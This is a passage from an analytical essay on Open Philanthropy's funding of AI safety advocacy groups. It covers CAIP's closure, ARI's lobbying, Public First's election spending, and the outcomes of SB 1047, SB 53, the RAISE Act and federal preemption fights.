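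CAIP was also the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. The bill would have provided $5 million to work out how laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should check their customers, in case a terrorist used AI to design a weapon and ordered the parts by post. Few people would call the bill radical. If Green-Lowe is right that no other group endorsed it, CAIP was doing useful work that better-funded groups had missed.

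CAIP had raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe hired people as fast as he could find them. CAIP reached its full size of ten staff in January 2025, but its funding that year fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe appealed to the public, and one reader gave $10,000. CAIP closed later in 2025.

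Green-Lowe listed eight funders that CAIP had approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. He did not say which funder gave which reason.

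Green-Lowe's list probably includes some cases that were not formal rejections. He wrote that some funders had "ghosted" CAIP, and a member of Manifund's staff replied that they had not spoken to CAIP before. This may be a misunderstanding. Manifund lets individual grantmakers make "independent calls", according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so CAIP could have approached one of them. Green-Lowe is also the only source for Open Philanthropy's refusal.

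### Was the bar too high or the group too weak?

Former staff have offered both explanations. Green-Lowe mainly blamed the funders, who in his view know research better than politics. One of his former colleagues at first held a similar view but changed it after talking to people who knew the funders, several of whom said CAIP's own shortcomings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

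According to the former colleague, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked skills such as technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The colleague thought any funder could reasonably count that against CAIP, but nobody consulted for the account thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

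These failings could explain a refusal, but they don't fully explain its timing. Much of the original team had left by early 2024, and donors were generous that year. When the money stopped in 2025, CAIP had three government relations staff who, according to Green-Lowe, each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. On paper, it was stronger than when donors had backed it after half an hour. Donors may have learned about the earlier trouble late, or judged the new team by the old team's reputation.

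A general bias against advocacy doesn't explain the timing either, since the funders' backgrounds can't have changed much in a year. The 2024 election had changed the political climate, and some funders told Green-Lowe that they had lost faith in politics. That probably wasn't Open Philanthropy's reason, because early in 2025 it was advertising for someone to lead its US advocacy grants.

Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI offers a comparison. Both groups lobbied in Washington on AI, and both started in 2023.

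| | CAIP | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(4) |
| Size | Budget of $1.6 million a year | Revenue of $5.24 million in 2024 |
| Main requests | Mandatory audits, and power to block a release | More moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards |
| Staff | Volunteers at first, experienced lobbyists later | A large team with substantial policy experience |
| Open Philanthropy | No grant | $3 million over two years |

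The descriptions of ARI's requests and staff come from Green-Lowe and his former colleague, who are in a sense ARI's rivals but wrote about it with respect. The comparison shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a young lobbying group. But ARI and Green-Lowe's group differed in the strength of both their teams and the laws they wanted, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

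The former colleague agreed that advocacy deserves a higher bar than research, because a failed study usually just wastes money, while a failed campaign can turn a political party against the cause. Muehlhauser's 2020 calculation leads to the same conclusion. But the former colleague thought the bar was too high, arguing that politics will shape AI law whether or not safety groups take part, so a funder that waits for nearly perfect advocates leaves the debate to worse ones.

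A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal warned small donors that when every major funder has passed on a group, they usually have a reason. Funders have little incentive to publish criticism, and the people they consult often want to stay anonymous. The warning is sensible for a donor with no inside knowledge, but the eight refusals were not necessarily independent judgements. Some funders relied on what third parties told them, and in such a small field one poor review could have reached several of them. The former colleague knew of no funder that had rejected CAIP without at least a brief evaluation, though such an evaluation may rely heavily on what others think.

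CAIP's 501(c)(4) status made it even harder to raise money from other donors, because many people keep their charitable money in accounts that can pay only charities. CAIP was setting up a sister charity for the roughly 40 per cent of its work that qualified, but the tax authorities had not yet approved it. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund already gave to 501(c)(4) groups, so CAIP's legal form can't have been the obstacle to its support.

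### Groups that want a halt, and political candidates

PauseAI US campaigns for a global treaty banning the development of superintelligence and of AI as generally capable as people until someone knows how to control it. By 2025 it had more than 15 local groups and had held over 100 meetings with policymakers. ControlAI also campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy's staff have given only general reasons for doubting this approach, such as Levin's worry about radical demands. Levin was not explaining a decision about PauseAI or ControlAI. Muehlhauser has encouraged the people most afraid of superintelligence to speak out, so he doesn't seem to consider such campaigns harmful in themselves.

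Green-Lowe also declined to campaign for a pause. When a reader asked what would change congressional aides' minds, he guessed that a blanket American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, though a smaller movement might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China were clearly willing to join. His guess is a fair argument against lobbying Congress for a pause in 2025, but also for funding people who might build such a movement.

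Some critics blame the donors' Anthropic shares for these groups' lack of funding. The charge would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had rejected a strong application from one of the groups, but no such rejection is known.

Open Philanthropy also has no known grants for AI-related work on behalf of candidates or political action committees, though the Action Fund could legally have supported some of it. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, citing the campaign finance site OpenSecrets, reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's own political gifts went overwhelmingly to Democrats, but those gifts don't reveal a grantmaking policy. CAIP did a small amount of election work, endorsing two congressional candidates who promised to promote AI safety. One was Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security commitments.

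### Limits set by Good Ventures

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and would not enter new ones for the time being. It wanted to focus on strategies "on which our leaders feel more bought in". Berger gave research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern as an example of what Good Ventures would not fund. He added that his staff would need a stronger case for any grant that took up much of the donors' attention. The announcement did not mention lobbying.

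Moskovitz discussed the decision with critics online. He said that controversial grants took his energy as well as his money, and that this was harder to bear when he was not convinced of the cause. As an example, he compared funding insect welfare with funding the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He was more willing to accept anxiety about retribution for the couple's national political work, which he called "a stressful side hustle", because he believed in the cause.

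Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, described a much stricter limit. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he said Moskovitz grew more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the interview "pretty one sided", and Habryka had a grievance because Open Philanthropy had cut much of its funding for his organisation. But Moskovitz partly accepted a similar complaint from him in the 2024 discussion, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

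If Habryka is right, advocacy groups would probably have suffered more than researchers, because a campaign is much more likely to embarrass a donor than a report on computer chips is. However, Open Philanthropy's largest known grants to AI advocates date from 2024, around when the limit was supposedly tightest. The limit may have excluded particular groups, but it did not stop Open Philanthropy from funding AI lobbying.

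The evidence of a limit on right-of-centre work is better. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, confirmed that Good Ventures had reservations about some right-of-centre advocacy, but said the real boundary was far from where Habryka had put it. For example, Good Ventures paid for Horizon fellows and other people who regularly dealt with Republicans. A reader asked him which kinds of advocacy he meant, but the thread contains no reply.

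The two also disagreed about how much such a limit mattered. Habryka thought Good Ventures provided about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own AI policy team, and Habryka conceded that the share there might be substantially lower. In 2024 Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other donors interested in AI risk, who together expected to give over $50 million. But these donors turned down most of its recommendations, so a group that Good Ventures would not support could easily get no funding.

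In October 2025, Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, as well as work on digital minds. By January 2026, almost a year after Republicans took control of Washington, the public call included a welcome to all political views.

### Who paid instead

Other funders supported several of the groups that have no known grant from Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | AI advocacy it supported |
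|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | CAIP, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode and PauseAI |
| Future of Life Institute | Encode, and its own 501(c)(4) |
| Lightspeed Grants | CAIP's launch |
| Private donors | CAIP, and right-of-centre groups that Open Philanthropy recommended |

Jaan Tallinn provides much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and the Future of Life Institute has received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin. Tallinn and Buterin have filled part of the gap, which is better than having only one rich donor but doesn't make the field very independent. Habryka, who helped set up Lightspeed Grants, says that it was meant to attract more donors and that Open Philanthropy declined to pay for its development and running costs. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more funders and was sorry if his staff had discouraged the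 effort.

Other funders avoided lobbying groups. Founders Pledge does not fund 501(c)(4) organisations, and the former CAIP colleague found no grants to them from the Long-Term Future Fund. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund said in 2025 that it would limit such grants. According to the former colleague, after CAIP closed, nobody was still developing a federal bill strong enough to reduce the risk substantially.

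### Kind of work, quality or ambition

The kind of work somewhat influenced what Open Philanthropy funded, but not enough to explain its refusal to fund CAIP. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that most of the AI money went to training people and producing knowledge, because his organisation was so unsure which risks were worst and what would reduce them. His team still paid for advocacy, sometimes under that name. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its AI grants, includes one to Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Open Philanthropy may have avoided mass protest and election campaigns altogether, but there is no record of it refusing to fund either.

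CAIP's ambitious bill probably hurt its chances of funding more in 2025 than it would have in 2023. CAIP was still asking for a government office that could block an AI release, while Open Philanthropy had stopped mentioning licences and was looking for goals that both parties could accept. But the bill's ambition can't be the whole explanation. Muehlhauser said grantees regularly advocated policies that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's fairly modest SB 53, had no publicly listed grant in 2025, even though Open Philanthropy's leaders praised that bill.

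Poor quality is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because former CAIP staff admitted to real problems and people close to the funders said those problems had been decisive. But the funder's assessment of quality may include a view about how ambitious a group's demands should be. One of its published criteria was "strategic judgment", and a grantmaker who agreed with Levin about radical demands could mark a group down on that criterion for asking Congress for too much. Open Philanthropy could therefore have rejected CAIP for its judgment without having any rule against ambitious laws, and CAIP could not have known whether Open Philanthropy would have funded a better team with the same bill.

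## How grantees changed and what became of the bills they pressed for

The clearest change among Open Philanthropy's AI grantees was the pairing of a charity with a lobbying group. ARI, the lobbying group that Open Philanthropy funded, already had a sister charity in 2025. CAIP, which Open Philanthropy did not fund, was still waiting for tax approval for one when it ran out of money that year. The president of one such pair went on to raise money for election campaigns. The grantees' effect on legislation is harder to establish. Groups with no known grant from Open Philanthropy sponsored California's two main AI safety bills. Open Philanthropy's money is easiest to find in the fight to stop Congress from overriding state laws.

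### A charity beside a lobbying group

ARI, the 501(c)(4), does the lobbying and political work. Its sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), is a 501(c)(3) and limits itself to issue promotion, policy research and development, and education, according to its *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*. This limit is stricter than the law requires. The two can share resources under a formal agreement, but each has to spend its donations on its own activities.

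For example, CRI could study how an incident-reporting system should work, write a proposed rule and explain it to congressional staff. ARI would take over and pay for the work once someone wanted to ask a senator to vote for a bill containing the rule.

The arrangement also lets the pair accept gifts from donors whose money can go only to charities. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation*, a recommendation from a group that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, praises CRI for filling the gap between policy ideas and their implementation. It credits the pair with early successes, including two letters. In one, 90 companies and civil society groups supported money for AI safety work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the other, more than 45 organisations asked federal lawmakers to make NIST's AI Safety Institute permanent. The second letter asked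 for legislation and the first probably did too, so both look like lobbying under the tax definition. A donor couldn't tell from the recommendation which half of the pair had paid for them.

The Institute for Progress had both a think tank and a lobbying arm before most of the AI groups did. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records a grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021 for a new think tank to do research and advocacy. The money came from the innovation policy programme, so it does not contradict the AI team's later start. The lobbying arm, IFP Action, dates from 2022.

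Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, lists IFP Action's 2023 revenue as $1,541,660. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund's two grants to it that year, one for AI policy and one for various public policies, add up to exactly that amount, so IFP Action seems to have had a single donor in 2023. It had no employees, spent only $212,136, and ended the year with more than $1.4 million in assets. A grant listed under one year can evidently pay for lobbying in a later one, so matching grants to bills by date is risky.

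ProPublica's *Lobbying by IFP Action* names three lobbyists, two of them former congressional aides. Not all of IFP Action's lobbying was about AI. Congress.wiki lists a filing by another firm, Slevin Advisory, which lobbied for IFP Action on visas for skilled workers and on tax.

### What the lobbying reports disclose

Organisations that employ federal lobbyists must report quarterly what they spend and which subjects they raise. ARI registered in March 2024 and reported spending $230,000 from July to September of that year (U.S. Senate, 2024), about a sixth of the roughly $1.35 million it spent on advocacy and lobbying in the whole year.

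The report names Douglass Calidas and Satya Thallam as lobbyists. Calidas had been chief of staff to Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Thallam had worked in the White House budget office and as chief economist of a Senate committee. Both had the kind of experience Green-Lowe wanted funders to pay for. An outside lobbying firm later registered to represent ARI as well, according to a form filed with the U.S. House of Representatives.

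Most of the report is too vague to show what ARI asked for. It gives the subject as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence", which could describe lobbying for or against almost any bill. The only specific reference is to the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. This fits the letter about NIST's funding and suggests that ARI handled the lobbying on it, as the pair's rules require.

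Federal lobbying reports also leave out a lot of advocacy. The disclosure law covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials, and preparation for those contacts. It doesn't cover advertisements asking the public to call a senator, or work in state legislatures, so the reports don't show who lobbied for a California bill.

Encode, an advocacy group that began as a youth movement, seems to have spent far less in Washington. A report in the U.S. Senate (2025) database shows spending of $50,000 from April to June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The report is probably Encode's, because Sunny Gandhi, who ran the group's political work, submitted it.

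### CSET, GovAI and Horizon

The older grantees mostly stayed out of campaigns for bills. CSET, GovAI and the Horizon Institute have no known lobbying arms, and none of them sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. CSET kept supplying analysis, and Horizon kept placing fellows without taking positions on policy.

GovAI moved closest to drafting law, though by a different route from ARI's. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI was lead author of a paper on regulating frontier AI that proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement, possibly including licences. This was much closer to a bill than the early Oxford paper on superintelligence. Anderljung then became a vice-chair of one of the expert groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

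The European Commission had invited experts to write the code, so this was official drafting rather than lobbying. Muehlhauser counted it among the successes of quiet work.

### Brad Carson and the move into elections

ARI's president is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. He was president of the University of Tulsa when he founded ARI in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur. In November 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, republished the announcement, which presented the new network as an answer to the technology industry's $100 million.

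Its main body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan. In April 2026 Carson said Public First Action had more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June it reported having raised $80 million. Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so about $60 million had come from other donors.

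Most of those donors are anonymous. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name. Anthropic's gift came on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. Six people had given directly to the super PACs under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

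No public document shows a grant from Coefficient Giving to Public First, but the Coefficient Giving Action Fund's tax return for 2026 is unlikely to be public before late 2027. The records do show that the same man led an organisation Open Philanthropy had funded and a campaign network whose donors are mostly secret. Critics who want to know how far the funder's influence extends into elections would need to know more about that network.

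The two organisations Carson leads also have different rules about money. ARI, where Carson is president, takes nothing from for-profit corporations and is "run fully independently of our donors", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Public First Action took $20 million from an AI company.

ARI openly lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including ARI's two founders. A profile of Carson in Roll Call (2026) was less direct, attributing some of ARI's money to philanthropic groups associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. A congressional aide who read only the profile might not realise that one of those groups also funded many of the experts the aide's office consults.

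ARI also formed its own political action committee. The committee's June 2026 report to the federal election regulator, signed by Gastfriend, covers the three weeks to 3 June and names New York's 23 June primary (FEC, 2026). Committees on the normal quarterly schedule file such a report only when they have put money into the primary it names, so ARI's committee had probably supported a candidate there.

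The best-known AI contest in that primary was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Public First Action supported him and Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost. Fortune (2026) described it as the only race so far in which the two sides of the AI industry's argument had fought each other.

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, suggested that Leading the Future's silence showed its leaders knew they had not caused the result. He may be right, but Public First had not prevented it either. By mid-2026, every other candidate Public First had supported, across 11 races, had won, according to CNBC. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries that had been decided. The most likely explanation for both opposing networks' high win rates is that both choose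 strong candidates.

The November results are also hard to attribute to campaign spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that crypto and AI super PACs went undefeated only in races they were always going to win, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Republicans with no connection to AI also lost. The results are better evidence that supporting safeguards did candidates little harm than that Public First's money elected anyone.

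### Who carried the four contests

The outcomes of bills are a more direct test of advocacy than election results. Four legislative fights took up much of the field's attention between 2024 and 2026.

| Contest | Lawmakers and main advocates | Known money from this funder at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security Project Action | None to the three sponsors; an earlier grant to the Center for AI Safety, a separate charity | Veto, September 2024 |
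| SB 53, California | Scott Wiener; Encode, Economic Security Project Action, Secure AI Project | None to the three sponsors | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes; Encode among the supporters | None to Encode | Law, December 2025, after the governor's changes |
| Federal preemption | Against it: ARI, Encode, state officials of both parties and many others | Two-year grants to ARI and CRI | Defeated twice in 2025; still a live proposal in late 2026 |

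"None" here means no grant appears in the public records, which have gaps. Kindora's list of the Action Fund's grants contains nothing for Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or the Secure AI Project. But the site seems to show only 50 grants, made up of all 29 from the 2024 return and the 21 largest from 2023, so a 2023 grant of less than $198,647 would be missing. Comparing Kindora's total with Grantable's suggests the list omits about $1.6 million of 2023 grants.

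### SB 1047

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are outside organisations that bring the author an idea, help draft the bill and lobby for it. Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047, and the three groups in the table sponsored it.

The Center for AI Safety, a charity that Open Philanthropy funded in late 2022, is easily confused with its separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was one of the bill's sponsors. Open Philanthropy had therefore helped to build the organisation behind a sponsor, but there is no record of it paying that sponsor to lobby for the bill. Like Open Philanthropy, the Economic Security Project is backed by a Facebook co-founder, but by Chris Hughes rather than Moskovitz.

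California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Over the summer, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and softened the penalties. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the weakened version by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against it than in May.

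Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

The sponsors helped write the bill that the legislature passed, so they clearly changed what it did. They did not persuade the governor, and Berger later wondered whether the first draft had made unnecessary enemies. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a weaker one of Open Philanthropy's own advocacy grants, since the sponsors don't appear among the recipients.

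On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop rules for AI.

### SB 53

Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and Economic Security Project Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. No public list shows an Open Philanthropy grant to the Secure AI Project before the bill became law, though one of its founders, Nick Beckstead, used to work at Open Philanthropy.

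The sponsors knew each other well. Calvin, who leads Encode's legal work, had previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. People who had lost the first campaign could apply what they had learned to the second, regardless of who was paying them.

The experts Newsom had appointed published their report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his bill to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

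Both sides of the argument about research and advocacy can find support in these events. Advocates got a demanding bill through the legislature, but the governor rejected it and asked researchers for advice. Their report made it easier for him to sign a smaller bill, which the advocates had ready. A funder would have had to support both groups to have its own grantees sponsoring the bill and providing the expert advice.

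The effect of the 2025 lobbying is less certain. Newsom had his own panel's advice, Anthropic's endorsement and a bill that required far less than the previous one. He might have signed something similar with little pressure. The sponsors' contribution is more visible in the choice of SB 53 as the vehicle and in the campaign's persistence than in his decision to sign.

Open Philanthropy played an even smaller part. Its leaders publicly praised the bill, and some of its early grants had paid for training and research in the field, but there is no evidence that it paid for the campaign.

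### The RAISE Act

Bores wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. Encode campaigned for it, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. ARI's federal lobbying reports don't cover state work, so they don't show whether ARI also lobbied in Albany.

In June 2025 the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. That is better evidence of bipartisan support than anything in the California contests, where Democrats could pass bills without Republican votes.

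Governor Kathy Hochul then held the bill for six months while technology companies lobbied against it. She signed it in December, after legislative leaders agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The original text would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting.

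Advocates had easily won passage in the legislature, but the decisive bargaining took place in the governor's office. The governor also decided the outcome in California, though Newsom vetoed SB 1047 outright after the legislature had already weakened it. A funder that judged its grantees by votes in the legislature would have counted both bills as victories.

California's law also made the compromise easier, because Hochul could offer companies one standard across two large states. A shared standard is useful to companies and gives regulators similar information. But the modest California law, which advocates had welcomed in September, became a reason to ask for less in December and helped to limit what New York's law contained. Levin thought small victories left less to ask for next time.

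### The fight over preemption in 2025

A federal preemption law could undo both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass H.R. 1, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Members were also voting on taxes and health spending, so the result is weak evidence of their opinions on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

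Open Philanthropy's money is easiest to trace in the fight over the moratorium. ARI had received its two-year general support grant in 2024, so it could still use the money for lobbying in the summer of 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, ARI helped organise a letter against the moratorium from 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states.

Many others opposed the moratorium, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety online and her state's protections for musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

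The 99 votes to remove the moratorium make the outcome look more certain than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Blackburn's change of mind seems to have mattered more than the other 98 votes, and her reasons didn't depend on ARI. The letter may have helped by showing Republicans that their own party's state legislators disliked the plan, but nobody has published evidence that it persuaded a particular senator.

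Supporters tried again in the autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out in December. There was no separate vote on it, so there is even less of a public record. A few negotiators decide what goes into such a bill, so well-connected lobbyists have a good chance of influencing it, but outsiders can check very little of what happened.

The grants to ARI probably paid for a useful part of a large coalition. ARI also had an easier task than the supporters of SB 1047, who had to win at every stage to pass their bill. ARI was defending the status quo, so its side could win if the bill it opposed was changed or failed.

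### Preemption in 2026

After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that, in the words of Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), "attempts to bar states from regulating AI". An executive order can direct the Justice Department to sue states or threaten their federal funds, but it can't repeal state laws, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act.

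They used many of the same methods as ARI. In January a coalition wrote to every member of Congress asking for a temporary federal override of certain state AI laws, saying that a patchwork of rules threatened national security (Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026)). In March the White House sent Congress a framework that also called for preemption.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious attempt at a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write some existing federal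 AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, more than 200 state lawmakers sent Congress a letter asking it to oppose the draft's preemption of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and another nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, organised the letter, which The Hill reported.

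The draft raised a difficult question for people who had supported Muehlhauser's ideas in 2023. He had wanted independent auditors to test frontier models, and the bipartisan bill would require audits of the leading companies, but it would also freeze state laws for three years. Because California and New York mostly require disclosure, someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk might accept the freeze in return for federal audits.

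There are good arguments for refusing the draft. Auditors might have little power to act on what they found, Congress could extend the freeze, and three years is a long time when AI is advancing this quickly. States would also lose the ability to respond to something nobody had predicted. But whether ARI's letter made a catastrophe less likely depends on what would have replaced the draft. Muehlhauser described this uncertainty in 2020. It affected how the funder chose grants, and it also made it hard to judge whether a grantee's victory was good news.

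Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). After the election, the industry still wanted preemption, a single federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), updated three days after the vote, still lists it as a central aim of the Leading the Future network. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill they pass to regulate AI will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He is likely to ask for preemption in return for signing.

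### Whether AI became a party issue

Open Philanthropy's staff feared that careless advocacy would turn AI safety into one party's cause. Legislative votes are poor evidence of whether this has happened, because the 2025 House vote was on a budget, the Senate voted after the outcome was settled, and preemption never came to a vote in the defence bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) used letters from state lawmakers more than once, so their signatures can be roughly compared. Of the 260 lawmakers who signed the first letter in 2025, 130 were Republicans and 129 were Democrats. A letter against another preemption proposal had 280 signatures, from 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans, according to ARI. The Republican share fell from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

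Some of that decline may reflect which legislators the organisers contacted or how much time they had. Republicans also had more reason to stay quiet as Trump made preemption one of his own priorities, though 103 of them still signed.

Journalists saw a similar change in Washington, where by March 2026 Capitol Hill was "gripped with escalating partisan disagreement" in an election year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). Democrats immediately opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, even though it had a Democrat's name on it.

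Trump's order disrupted the usual party positions on regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* points out that it went against the wishes of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the industry's political money and won a seat in the state Senate.

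Public First's separate committees for the two parties are an attempt to keep that sort of Republican in office. A commenter on Transformer's article thought the plan was backfiring because Public First was funding Trump-supporting conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety and annoying possible allies on the left by entering their primaries. Supporting both parties protects a cause only if the winning candidates keep their promises, and those elected in November have not yet taken their seats.

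Open Philanthropy's grantees are hard to blame for the growing division. ARI recruited Republicans throughout, and its early lobbyists had worked for both parties. The president's decision to make preemption his policy gave Republicans a much stronger reason to change sides than anything ARI is known to have done. Green-Lowe and one of his readers believed that advocates had added to the division by taking their ideas to the Biden administration in 2023. That may be so, but Open Philanthropy had not yet made its largest known grants for AI advocacy.
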